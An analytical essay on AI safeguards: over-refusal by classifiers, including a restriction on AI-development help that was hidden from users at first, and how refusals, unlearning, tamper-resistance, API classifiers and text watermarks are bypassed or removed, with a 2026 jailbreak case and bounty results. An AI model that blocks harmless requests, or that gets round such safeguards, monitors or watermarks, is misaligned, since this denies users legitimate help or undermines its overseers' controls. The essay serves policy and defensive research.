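1. Within six months of the release of any open-weight model that reaches a million downloads, someone will publish an altered version or a program that removes most of its refusals and requires no special skill. Outsiders took about six months to defeat part of Nvidia's limiter. A popular model whose refusals still held after six months of serious attempts would contradict this.

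2. Testers will continue to find bypasses for API models, but at least half of the published ones will stop working within 90 days. The basis for this is thin, because none of the four restrictions ran on a server and the nearest parallel is the contest between streaming services and VPNs. The prediction fails if most published bypasses still work after 90 days, or if independent testers spend a year on a major provider's model and find none.

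3. Providers will not give up a safeguard merely because someone has published a bypass. They will withdraw it when its sponsor loses interest, for example after a change in the law or the market. If two or more major providers dropped a safeguard within six months of a public bypass, put nothing in its place and gave the bypass as their reason, this would be wrong.

4. If a safeguard in a general-purpose AI product blocks more than 1 percent of harmless requests, the provider will loosen or replace it within a year. Adobe turned down early banknote detectors because they made too many such mistakes. A provider that knowingly left the error rate above 1 percent for longer than a year would be a counterexample.

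5. Safeguards will hold back novices much more than experts. When researchers test both groups on the same harmful task, with and without the safeguard, it will reduce the novices' success rate by at least twice the percentage by which it reduces the experts'. A well-run comparison that found roughly equal reductions would count against the idea that friction mainly stops casual misuse.

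## Safeguards inside models that anyone can download

An open-weight AI model is more like a DVD player than an online service. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the developer, and the developer can't cut off their access. A safeguard in such a model has to work against users who may want to remove it.

### Declining a request and lacking the ability

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. In this stage, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents. Shorter rounds of training then shape how it uses that knowledge. Developers can add safeguards before pretraining, after it, or outside the model.

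| Safeguard | Where it sits | What the model can still do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filter for requests and answers | A second program that comes with the model | Everything it learned |
| Trained refusals | The weights, after pretraining | Everything it learned |
| Removal of knowledge, or "unlearning" | The weights, after pretraining | Often much of what it seemed to have lost |
| Training to resist later changes | The weights, usually together with refusals or unlearning | Depends on the safeguard it protects |
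| Filtered training data | The choice of documents before pretraining | Only what the remaining documents taught it |

An owner can choose not to run the separate filter. Tse and colleagues say it is still worth including because it prevents accidental misuse, deters unsophisticated users and gives companies that build on the model a starting point. A school that sets up a homework helper, for example, wants the filter to work. But *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) points out that such filters can't prevent anyone from changing the weights.

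A model's training to refuse certain requests is stored in its weights, but the model keeps the ability to fulfill them. Nvidia's graphics cards with mining limits were similar, since their chips could always mine at full speed. Nvidia's mining processors had no display outputs, and software could not add them. A model that never learned a subject is more like a mining processor, except that its owner can still try to teach it the subject.

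Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a model. Tse and colleagues report that it has tended to hide the knowledge instead, and that the knowledge came back after very little further training, even on unrelated material.

A model that declines to answer, one with hidden knowledge and one that never learned the subject may all fail an ordinary exam. Testers can distinguish them only by trying to bring the ability back, so research on these safeguards consists largely of attempts to undo them.

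### Training meant to resist later changes

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method for making safeguards survive fine-tuning. During training, a simulated attacker repeatedly tries to undo the safeguard, and the method adjusts the model's weights so that these attempts fail. The team reported that its safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples.

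Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) soon re-examined the claim in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using several case studies of such defences. They concluded that even testing a defence is extremely difficult and that the results can easily make it look more durable than it is. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), this work and another re-test found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

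Test results can mislead because they depend on which attacks the testers choose. A defence that holds against one kind of change to the model may fail against another, and small choices in how testers carry out an attack can decide the outcome. A team that tests only the attacks it trained the model to resist will probably get results that overstate how well the defence works.

The same problem affects the whole field. Casper and colleagues write that teams proposing a defence often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that in outside tests the best methods last only several hundred training steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats this estimate. The two figures are closer than they look because each step uses many examples. With 16 examples per step, 300 steps cover 4,800 examples. Even so, several hundred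 steps is not much work for someone who already knows how to fine-tune a model.

Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) made these comparisons more consistent in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They also tried a range of settings for each attack on each model, which makes the comparison fairer because a badly tuned attack makes any defence look strong. Triplet was a leading defence among those that developers apply after pretraining, though a defence that does well against these nine attacks could still fail against a different one.

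Few developers report using these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most-downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025. None mentioned training to resist tampering. Only OpenAI had reported testing what hostile fine-tuning could do to its model, gpt-oss. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. Some developers may take measures that they don't publish.

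Casper and colleagues acknowledge that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models. These safeguards also seem to lack a sponsor as committed as the central banks are to banknote detection.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model learned from the full collection of documents. For the others, the team removed documents related to biological threats, using a program that flagged any document containing at least two specialist terms. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the flagged documents, while in a milder one they kept some harmless ones that a second program identified.

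Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used in training. The team tested what the models had learned with exam questions that are harmless themselves but require knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on the original exam, so the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when they had to judge each answer on its own. Their general knowledge and common-sense reasoning did not noticeably suffer. When the team then tried to teach them the missing subject, the models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after pretraining could withstand.

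Filtering also held up better when models were fine-tuned for harmless purposes. Companies often fine-tune an open model on their own documents, which can unintentionally weaken its safeguards. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary encyclopedia articles, the safeguards added after pretraining soon stopped working, but the filtered models gained no knowledge of biological threats.

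The strictest filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless. These are also false positives, but the model's users never see them. A vaccine researcher might notice only that the model is poor at virology.

Filtering can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it later. The filtered models answered well when the question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding another safeguard after pretraining helped, but none of the combinations withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters more if the model can explain or combine material that the user couldn't make sense of alone than if the user could have found and understood the passage without it.

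According to Casper and colleagues, filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but not for general tendencies, such as toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They also mention that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Computer security is especially awkward to filter, because finding flaws to fix them takes much of the same knowledge as finding flaws to exploit them.

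### The dispute over what filtering achieves

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They reasoned that two models with different weights can give exactly the same answers but learn at different speeds. In a short test, an adjustment that took little computation and left the filtered model's answers unchanged let it learn its practice questions about as well as the unfiltered model did. They concluded that filtering might give little or no resistance to tampering.

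On questions outside the practice set, the adjusted model averaged 54 percent and the unfiltered one 60 percent, so part of the difference may have remained. Each model had only three runs, and scores varied by several points between runs, so it is hard to be sure.

In the reverse experiment, Rosati and colleagues made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the original filtered one without removing any of its knowledge. This result is more worrying for testers, because a model could pass a test of resistance while still containing the dangerous knowledge.

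Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to improve on filtering whole documents by removing individual words and phrases from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

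The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model learned during pretraining, not how hard it is to teach it the subject afterwards. In Rathi and Radford's separate test of hostile fine-tuning, filtering was about ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method. They also found that they could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a developer can use both filtering and refusals.

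In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. At intervals during pretraining, they adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text. Bringing a 1-billion-parameter model up to an unfiltered model's level then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. If the result holds for dangerous subjects, anyone trying to restore a suppressed ability would need far more specialist material, which may be harder to get than computing power.

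*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that, among models that learn from protein sequences instead of sentences, larger ones needed more data to recover what filtering had made them miss about viruses. Larger models learn faster from each example, which should help an attacker, but this was outweighed because an unfiltered large model also learns more in the first place, so the filtered one has further to catch up. Once a model with 3 billion parameters had recovered, however, it performed almost exactly like an unfiltered one.

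All these models are small. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 753 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The same trends may not hold at that size.

A capable model might also deduce what its developer left out. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026), researchers made three models unlearn 20 well-known methods for solving computing problems. Without hints, at least one model recovered 11 of the 12 methods with easier test problems, but none recovered any of the six with the hardest. Some of the recoveries may have relied on knowledge that the unlearning did not remove.

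Reasoning probably helps less with biology. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, suggests that much dangerous biological knowledge consists of specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from documents. A model can't work out the result of an experiment by reasoning alone, as it can a mathematical method. The company calls this a hypothesis and accepts that general reasoning may make up for more of the missing knowledge than it hopes.

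### Why nobody can recall a published model

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that open-weight models "come with no undo button". The developer can delete the model from its website but not from other people's computers. Downloaded copies run without contacting the developer, so it can't switch them off or send them a repair. It usually doesn't know who has them.

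Licences do little to control how people use open models. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open models, but Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people had used them for Chinese military purposes. Tse and colleagues say that restrictions on use often disappear when someone alters a model and uploads the new version.

The developer can publish a safer successor, but anyone who relies on a weakness in the old version will keep that version. Old copies lose some of their value as newer models overtake them, but a model good enough to help with a particular crime remains good enough when better models exist.

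Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Developers can't take back a model's weights once they have published them, so they have a good reason to wait when the evidence about the model is unclear. They can still publish the weights later, but researchers and small companies have to do without the model in the meantime.

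### Releasing a model as if its safeguards were already gone

If anyone can remove a model's refusals, a developer learns little about the risk of releasing it by counting how often it refuses. Thinking Machines therefore judged its open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, by fine-tuning versions to comply with harmful requests and testing those versions' abilities related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

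These versions did no better than open models people could already download. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling and found nothing that would meaningfully increase the danger. The company concluded that releasing the weights was unlikely to add much risk. Its reasoning resembles the argument about substitutes for Photoshop.

The weakness of this approach is that each release can raise the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose each new model may add up to 5 percent to the risk from the models already available. After 15 releases, the total risk could be about twice the original (1.05¹⁵), even if every company followed the rule. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

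Their framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone if the risk remains acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards. In the yellow zone, they should restrict access or widen it in stages, and in the red zone they should suspend the release. An open model should also count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, since its developer can't monitor users or withdraw access. Z.ai helped write the framework, so at least one major developer is more likely to use it, but this also means a company with models to release helped set the standard.

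Z.ai had already tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. On 14 August 2026, it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in controlled conditions during that time. Z.ai also acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

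eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay gave defenders a head start, because maintainers of open-source software could begin to fix the more than 2,400 flaws that Z.ai said its models had found. But two weeks is short, because some administrators take years to install fixes.

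Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, responded that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI had a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites a July test in which American and British government institutes evaluated Kimi K3, another leading open model. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of 41 tasks, whereas the best closed models, with their safeguards off, averaged 20.

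That is reassuring about Kimi K3 but less so about GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests on the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54 percent and Kimi K3 32 percent. GLM-5.2, the previous version, scored 24 percent, so an assessment of one open model can be out of date by the next release.

### Is it worth making removal harder?

The case for trying is strongest if a safeguard only needs to last a limited time. A safeguard that holds for two years could give governments time to improve their defences against disease, and software companies time to fix old flaws. Copy protection on a computer game can provide nearly all its benefit in twelve weeks. A safeguard can also protect people who don't want to remove it, such as a company that would otherwise weaken its model by accident.

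But removing these safeguards is still quick and cheap. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The longest attacks in the *Deep Ignorance* study took less than a day of computing. These figures are for small models, and the largest models take far more computing power to change.

Computing also gets cheaper. Suppose removing a safeguard costs $100,000 today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, removing it costs about $3,700. For removal to still cost $100,000 by then, the developer would need a safeguard that costs $2.7 million to remove today.

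The bigger difficulty is that one person can remove a safeguard and share the altered model with everyone else. Raising the cost of removal from $100 to $100,000 greatly reduces the number of people who could do it, but that doesn't help much if one of them is willing to share the result. It helps more if the only people with enough money are criminals or governments that prefer to keep the altered model to themselves.

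Weak safeguards can do harm if people trust them too much, because a developer that believes its model is tamper-resistant may release it when it would otherwise have kept it closed. The warning from Qi and colleagues about misleading tests therefore matters for release decisions. The safest policy would be to build the safeguard and then decide whether to release the model as if the safeguard did not exist, but a company that does this gets less credit for its investment in the safeguard.

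Refusing to publish the weights avoids these problems but creates others. Gomes argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will move to informal channels and foreign providers where oversight is weaker. Most countries can't train leading models, so an open model may be their only way to use AI without sending their data abroad. He also notes that customers can remove a closed model's safeguards if the provider lets them fine-tune it.

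His evidence for the shift is indirect. He cites a survey in which 69 percent of cybersecurity leaders suspected or had proof that employees used banned public AI tools. He also describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips. These examples show that people evade restrictions, but they don't measure how many would turn to a more dangerous model if a particular open one were unavailable. Downloaded models are also hard to supervise, so switching away from one would reduce oversight less than leaving a monitored service.

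The objection is stronger when the restriction blocks legitimate work. In 2026, Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, suffered a break-in that involved OpenAI's models. The investigators needed the same knowledge as an attacker, and Axios reports that they used GLM-5.2, an open model, after the guardrails on leading American models blocked their requests.

Gomes accepts that monitored access at a subsidised price would keep more people where they can be overseen. This is close to the staged releases recommended by Thinking Machines and by Tse and colleagues. His argument is therefore stronger against blanket restrictions than against safeguards or short delays. But a delay may be hard to maintain if a competitor publishes an equally capable model first.

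### How the predictions hold up

The prediction that someone will publish an easy way around a popular model's refusals within six months of its release looks likely to hold. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, and Thinking Machines takes this possibility into account when planning its releases. A proper test would compare each popular model's release date with the date of its first altered copy.

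As the older cases suggested, developers have also kept safeguards that they know people can remove. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests even though it was about to publish the weights. Refusals still matter to ordinary customers, and adding them costs far less than training the model.

The prediction that safeguards hold back novices much more than experts is less certain. It should hold on the day of release, when removing the refusals still takes some skill. Once an altered copy is available, a novice only has to download it, and experts may lose most of their advantage. For the largest models, a novice also needs expensive computers or someone willing to run the model for them.

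Filtering the training data may preserve the gap between novices and experts for longer. A novice who downloads a filtered model would have to find the missing material and train the model on it, or know which documents to give it. An expert is better at both. But this protection would also shrink if someone trained a filtered model on the missing material and published it, and researchers have not yet run an experiment comparing the two groups.

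## Safeguards on models reached through a provider's servers

An AI provider enforces its rules on its own servers, as does a streaming service that blocks viewers by location, but customers can still mislead either one. The AI provider can read what a customer types but has to guess what the customer will do with the answer.

Anthropic has described its safeguards in some detail, though it has a commercial interest in them. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. Version 5.1 followed in September and version 5.2 in November.

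### From the account check to the later review

Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to write code for breaking into a hospital's computers. The provider can stop the request, or respond to it later, at six points.

1. **The account.** The provider knows which account sent the request and can apply stricter rules to some accounts than to others. When Fable 5.1 came out, Anthropic removed a feature from newly opened developer accounts because people had used it to copy the model's abilities.
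2. **A classifier on the request.** In the newer design that Anthropic describes, a cheap check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. This adds only about 1 percent to the computing cost.
3. **The model's own refusal.** If the classifier misses the request, the model may still decline because of its training.
4. **A classifier on the answer.** Some requests look harmless until the model begins to answer them, so the provider also checks what the model writes.
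5. **Later review.** With Fable 5, Anthropic began to keep all traffic for 30 days, so that it could look for attacks spread over many innocent-looking requests.
6. **A ban or an update.** The provider can close the account, or retrain the classifier so that the same trick fails for everyone.

At launch, when a classifier blocked a request, the customer got an answer from an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and a notice about the switch. Anthropic considered this a far better experience than a refusal. A programmer with a lawful question still gets help, though the answer may be worse. A criminal may get an answer too, so the arrangement is safe only if the older model refuses or can't help much.

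The account check is probably the weakest of the six. Anthropic admits that it cannot reliably verify a user's nationality in real time. It also reports that companies trying to copy its models use thousands of fake accounts, and a ban does little to stop someone who can easily open another account.

Later review is more useful, but it requires storing data, which businesses dislike. In September Anthropic announced a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and, by default, leaves any human review to the customer. Anthropic expects to detect misuse as well as before, and most companies have good reason to catch a dishonest employee. But a criminal who runs the company would not report their own misuse, so the automatic checks have to be enough to catch it.

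Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls these requests a safety margin, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier still gets only harmless answers. Adobe made the opposite choice for banknote detection, where a single failure does far less damage.

### A bypass and its repair in June 2026

Researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards.

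Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. It called the bypass narrow and argued that if governments recalled models over such findings, companies could hardly release new ones.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic then trained a classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the recall was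 justified.

*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also reports the 99 percent figure, which would be less reassuring without the other checks. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting through and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But they would also trigger the classifier about 99 times, which gives the provider plenty of reason to look at their account. Anthropic adds that the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

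Makers of discs and graphics cards had no comparable remedy because owners could keep an old player or driver, whereas nobody can keep an old copy of Fable 5's classifier. But the repair left ordinary customers without the model for almost 19 days, and the new classifier flagged harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

This case fits two of the predictions drawn from the older technologies. The first was that at least half of published bypasses for API models would stop working within 90 days, and this one mostly stopped working in less than three weeks. However, it is only one case, and a company whose product is off the market has an unusually strong reason to hurry. The second prediction was that providers would not abandon a safeguard just because someone had bypassed it, and Anthropic made its safeguard stricter.

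The company also began to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal has four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort and skill it takes to use
- how easily other people can find it

The last two criteria would have been useful for the older restrictions, because they help show how soon a first bypass will become one that needs no skill. The first criterion accounts for substitutes, so Amazon's technique would score low on it if Anthropic's tests are right.

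### How long testers needed

Testers are most interested in universal jailbreaks, which make a model answer a whole class of harmful requests. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten test questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Tests of the next system, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used eight questions. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards.

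| Safeguards tested | Time spent by testers | Universal jailbreak? |
|---|---:|---|
| First classifiers, 2025 | About 4,720 hours | None found |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | Over 1,700 hours | None found |
| Fable 5, outside bounty, June 2026 | Over 1,000 hours | None found |

The 4,720 hours are an estimate, based partly on a survey of the testers, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The January result of zero successes doesn't prove that a universal jailbreak is impossible. It suggests that testers like these would need more than about 570 hours on average to find one, because at a rate of one every 567 hours they would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. An attacker may also be satisfied with an answer to only one question out of eight.

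The prototype that withstood the 2025 bounty was too strict for ordinary use because, Anthropic reported, it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but Anthropic had tested its resistance only with artificially generated attacks. The 2026 system was a clearer improvement because people tested it at length and its refusal rate was 0.05 percent.

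Government testers have had more success in getting past safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute has tested leading models since November 2023 and published its results in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Safeguards were improving, but the UK government acknowledged that testers could get past every system in some way and that protection varied between companies.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that the time its experts needed to break some models' safeguards rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Safeguards against biological misuse took them 5 hours to break, while those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

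Davies attributed the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in how hard models were to break. The safeguard work could explain the gap between biology and other subjects, because developers have put much of their effort into blocking help with weapons.

The figures of seven hours and several thousand hours are hard to compare because the testers, models and standards of success all differed. The testers' skill seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic reported that the institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a brief first round of testing, while the outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Most of the institute's published times come from December 2025, so they don't cover Fable 5 or its successors.

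None of these tests gave novices and experts the same task, so they can't settle whether safeguards hold back novices much more than experts, though one result suggests they do. An outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none. Someone who only copies a technique from the internet would probably fail. But each attempt was a single request, and a patient attacker can keep talking to the model.

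### One model with two sets of safeguards

Providers can offer the same model with different safeguards to different customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on the same model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need fewer restrictions for defensive security or medical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through one of two verification programmes.

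The stakes are clearest in biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with version 5.2 in which 16 participants worked on viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of them thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, but graders gave none of the participants' plans more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

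Adobe's banknote detector examines only the image, but Anthropic can also consider who is asking. Under version 5.1, a biologist who passed the check got looser rules for biology, while the other safeguards stayed in place.

Nintendo and Nvidia also sold similar hardware with different restrictions, but they had commercial reasons to keep the versions separate. Anthropic charges the same $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so it earns nothing extra per token by lifting the safeguards.

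Verification takes time and leaves people out. In September, only certain American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was still negotiating wider access with the US government. A small laboratory in Kenya may have as good a reason to study a virus as one in Boston. Approved accounts are also a target for theft, because they give access to a version of the model that criminals could not get by signing up.

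Anthropic's third option for security work is Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1. Business customers can use it to find flaws in their code and suggest repairs, but they cannot send arbitrary requests to the stronger model.

### Marks in AI-written text

Claude's newer models also leave a hidden mark in the text they write, much as laser printers leave dots on a page. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would fit equally well. For example, either "grey" or "overcast" could follow "The weather today was cold and".

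Normally a random number determines which word a language model produces next. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. The text looks just as random to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match it more often than they would by chance.

In a simplified example, a passage contains 200 choices between two equally good words. Claude's text matches the key all 200 times, and anyone else's matches it about 100 times by luck. If an editor then disturbs 120 of the choices in Claude's text, the other 80 still match and about 60 of the disturbed ones match by luck, for a total of about 140. Fewer than one in 100 million passages without the mark would reach 140 matches. Real choices are seldom this evenly balanced, so the actual method needs more text to reach the same confidence.

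This fits Anthropic's view that light editing probably won't remove the mark but a complete rewrite will. The mark is weaker in short passages, facts and computer code, because they leave fewer choices of wording. Raschka, an independent AI researcher, points out that someone can also have another model without a watermark rephrase the text. This bypass takes no skill and was available from the start, though he thinks it may make the text worse because the other model has to change words in many places.

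Someone who rewrites a text can't easily tell whether the mark has gone, because Anthropic offers its detector only to certain organisations, such as regulators, the police, news media and fact-checkers. People who try to remove printer dots also can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. Anthropic plans to widen access to the detector, which would help readers but would also let people keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark.

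Unlike a printer's serial number, Claude's mark does not identify a person, organisation or conversation. It is therefore much less of a threat to whistleblowers, but also much less useful to the police, who would need the provider's account records to find out who had requested a text.

The mark can't show how much Claude contributed, either. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press officer who uses Claude to tidy or translate a human draft could produce a marked press release. A translation carries the mark, since Claude chooses every word. If Claude corrects only the grammar, it may make too few changes for the mark to be detected.

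Printer makers added tracking dots under a private arrangement, but the EU's AI Act has required providers serving the European market to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Older models have a transition period. Anthropic and about 190 others signed a code of practice in July. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, new models carry the marks from launch.

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. Raschka found this puzzling, since the company adds the mark while the model writes, so it would not have to train a separate European model. A reader told him that the law may also apply to text written elsewhere and used in the EU.

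Anthropic attaches a signed note to images and some other files, naming Claude as a tool used to make or process them. Anyone with the right software can read the note. It is stored separately from the picture itself, so a screenshot doesn't copy it.

### Looser rules and false positives

Providers can end a restriction whenever they choose. Fable 5 went on sale with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. People could get more help with laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork, but virology, toxicology and the design of molecules remained off limits.

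Anthropic changed its rules for cybersecurity in September. The company's *Made with Fable 5.1* promised programmers about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction came from the new rules rather than from fewer mistakes, because anyone could now use the model to find software flaws, though not to write code that exploits them.

Amazon's researchers had also bypassed Fable 5's safeguards in June mostly to have it find flaws. The bypass led the government to force a recall, but 81 days later most of what the researchers had got the model to do was permitted. The code that exploited one of the flaws would still break the rules.

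One would expect these changes if providers loosen any safeguard that blocks more than 1 percent of harmless requests. It is unclear whether Fable 5's classifiers ever blocked that many. Anthropic reported that they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a session can contain many requests. If 5 percent of sessions had at least one block and each session had 20 independent requests, only about 0.26 percent of requests would have been blocked. Either way, Anthropic loosened the biology rules within two months, so customers' complaints may matter even when a safeguard blocks well under 1 percent of harmless requests.

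Customers can only complain about restrictions they know about. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 also limited help with developing advanced language models, at first without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, the company apologised and made the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false positives.

Researchers could test Photoshop's banknote detector on their own computers, but Fable 5's users had no program to examine. If a model gives poor answers on some subject, an outsider may find it very hard to tell whether the provider is quietly making them worse or the model is just bad at the subject.

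### Open-weight substitutes

A safeguard on a server also loses its effect when people can download a model that does the same job. The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, but the gap varies widely by task. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could already reproduce everything in Amazon's report when Anthropic tested it in June 2026. A month later, its successor, Kimi K3, was still far behind the best closed models at serious break-ins.

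The delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones limits how long even a perfect safeguard can help. If a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in January and in an open-weight model in September, the provider's classifier can keep the ability out of public reach for at most eight months. The classifier may still help for somewhat longer, because the largest open models are expensive to run.

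Eight months can still be valuable. In April, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to organisations that defend important software, so they could look for flaws in it before attackers had anything as good.

Providers also try to keep the gap from closing. Developers can train a new model on many answers from a better one, which is called distillation, and then publish the new model without safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers screen for such attempts and send the requests to a weaker model. This protects both the public and Anthropic's business, which could lose customers to cheaper competitors, so the company would want it even if it cared only about profit.

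### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A powerful customer may demand that a provider remove a restriction. Early in 2026, Anthropic declined to drop two limits on the Pentagon's use of its model, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of American citizens. The Pentagon designated the company a national security risk under a rarely used supply-chain law, although according to the Yale Journal on Regulation it could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing procedures.

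The government's lawyers argued in May that the military could not rely on a company that might "pull the plug" at any time because of its "ideological" views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the same time, the administration was looking for ways to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats. A lawyer for Anthropic replied that the government could choose not to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

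In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government told the appeals court that this ruling was irrelevant because the two designations were made under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 25 September, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

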